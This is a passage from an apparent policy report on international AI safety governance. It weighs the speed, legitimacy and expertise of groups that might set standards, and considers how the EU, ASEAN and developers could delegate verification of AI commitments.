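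Results may be the most persuasive source of standing, but a new body has none. METR and Redwood Research earned some standing by investigating the attack on Hugging Face, though no government had appointed them. They could investigate only because OpenAI let them. A new body therefore needs consent or legal power before it can produce any results.

Consent matters less for inspecting than for binding a state, because governments can rely on a report from inspectors they did not appoint. They do have to believe that the inspectors were competent and free to publish what they found.

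### Has the trade-off of 2024 eased?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared three groups that might set safety standards. The first was the ten states and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration. The second was either that group plus China, or the United States and China alone. The third was the joint AI committee of two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC. That committee had 39 participating members.

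| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a standard it could set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

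The middle rating for legitimacy is surprisingly high, because a US-China group would probably meet behind closed doors and leave out most of the world. The paper predicts that standards backed by the two leading powers will spread anyway. It also suggests avoiding the trade-off by having a small group write a standard quickly and then submit it to the ISO/IEC committee. But that committee typically revises standards every five years. At Tarassenko's rate of one generation every four months, developers would release 15 generations of models between revisions.

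The trade-off has eased a little since 2024, because a broad group can now, in principle, draw on more expertise. The network of AI safety institutes includes Kenya, which was not among the Seoul signatories, and Malaysia is setting up its own institute. The UN now has a scientific panel that can give all member states the same account of the risks.

In practice most of that expertise is new or untested, and the gap in legitimacy remains. China was not a founding member of the institutes' network, and the US-China dialogue has yet to publish a common standard. The small group's expertise also depends on access to new models, a weakness that the 2024 ratings did not capture. It became clear in September 2026, when the White House interrupted Britain's access. If only American testers can see a model in time, a group of allies loses much of its advantage over a broader group.

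### What a written delegation would contain

The clearest evidence that a regional body can verify commitments on behalf of states would be a document in which its members say so. The document would have to name the commitment to be checked, let the body's staff see records and enter sites without asking permission each time, and allow them to report their findings to governments outside the region. A general statement of support for AI safety cooperation would not be enough.

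The EU could most easily verify commitments made by companies, because its members have already given the Commission the necessary powers. To verify promises about governments' own AI projects, it would also need each member's consent, because national security lies outside its authority. ASEAN could start with a narrower agreement, such as one letting its network count advanced chips in members' data centres. The United States and China, as hosts of frontier developers, would also have to accept the result. If they agreed to rely on an ASEAN chip count, the lack of a frontier developer in the region would matter much less.

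For developers, the equivalent is a contract that a court can enforce. It would let a standards body examine a member's models, publish any failure, and penalize a member for leaving just before a bad verdict. Signatures from Meta, xAI and at least one leading Chinese developer would matter most, because the three companies planning the Standards Authority have already shown they are willing to work together.
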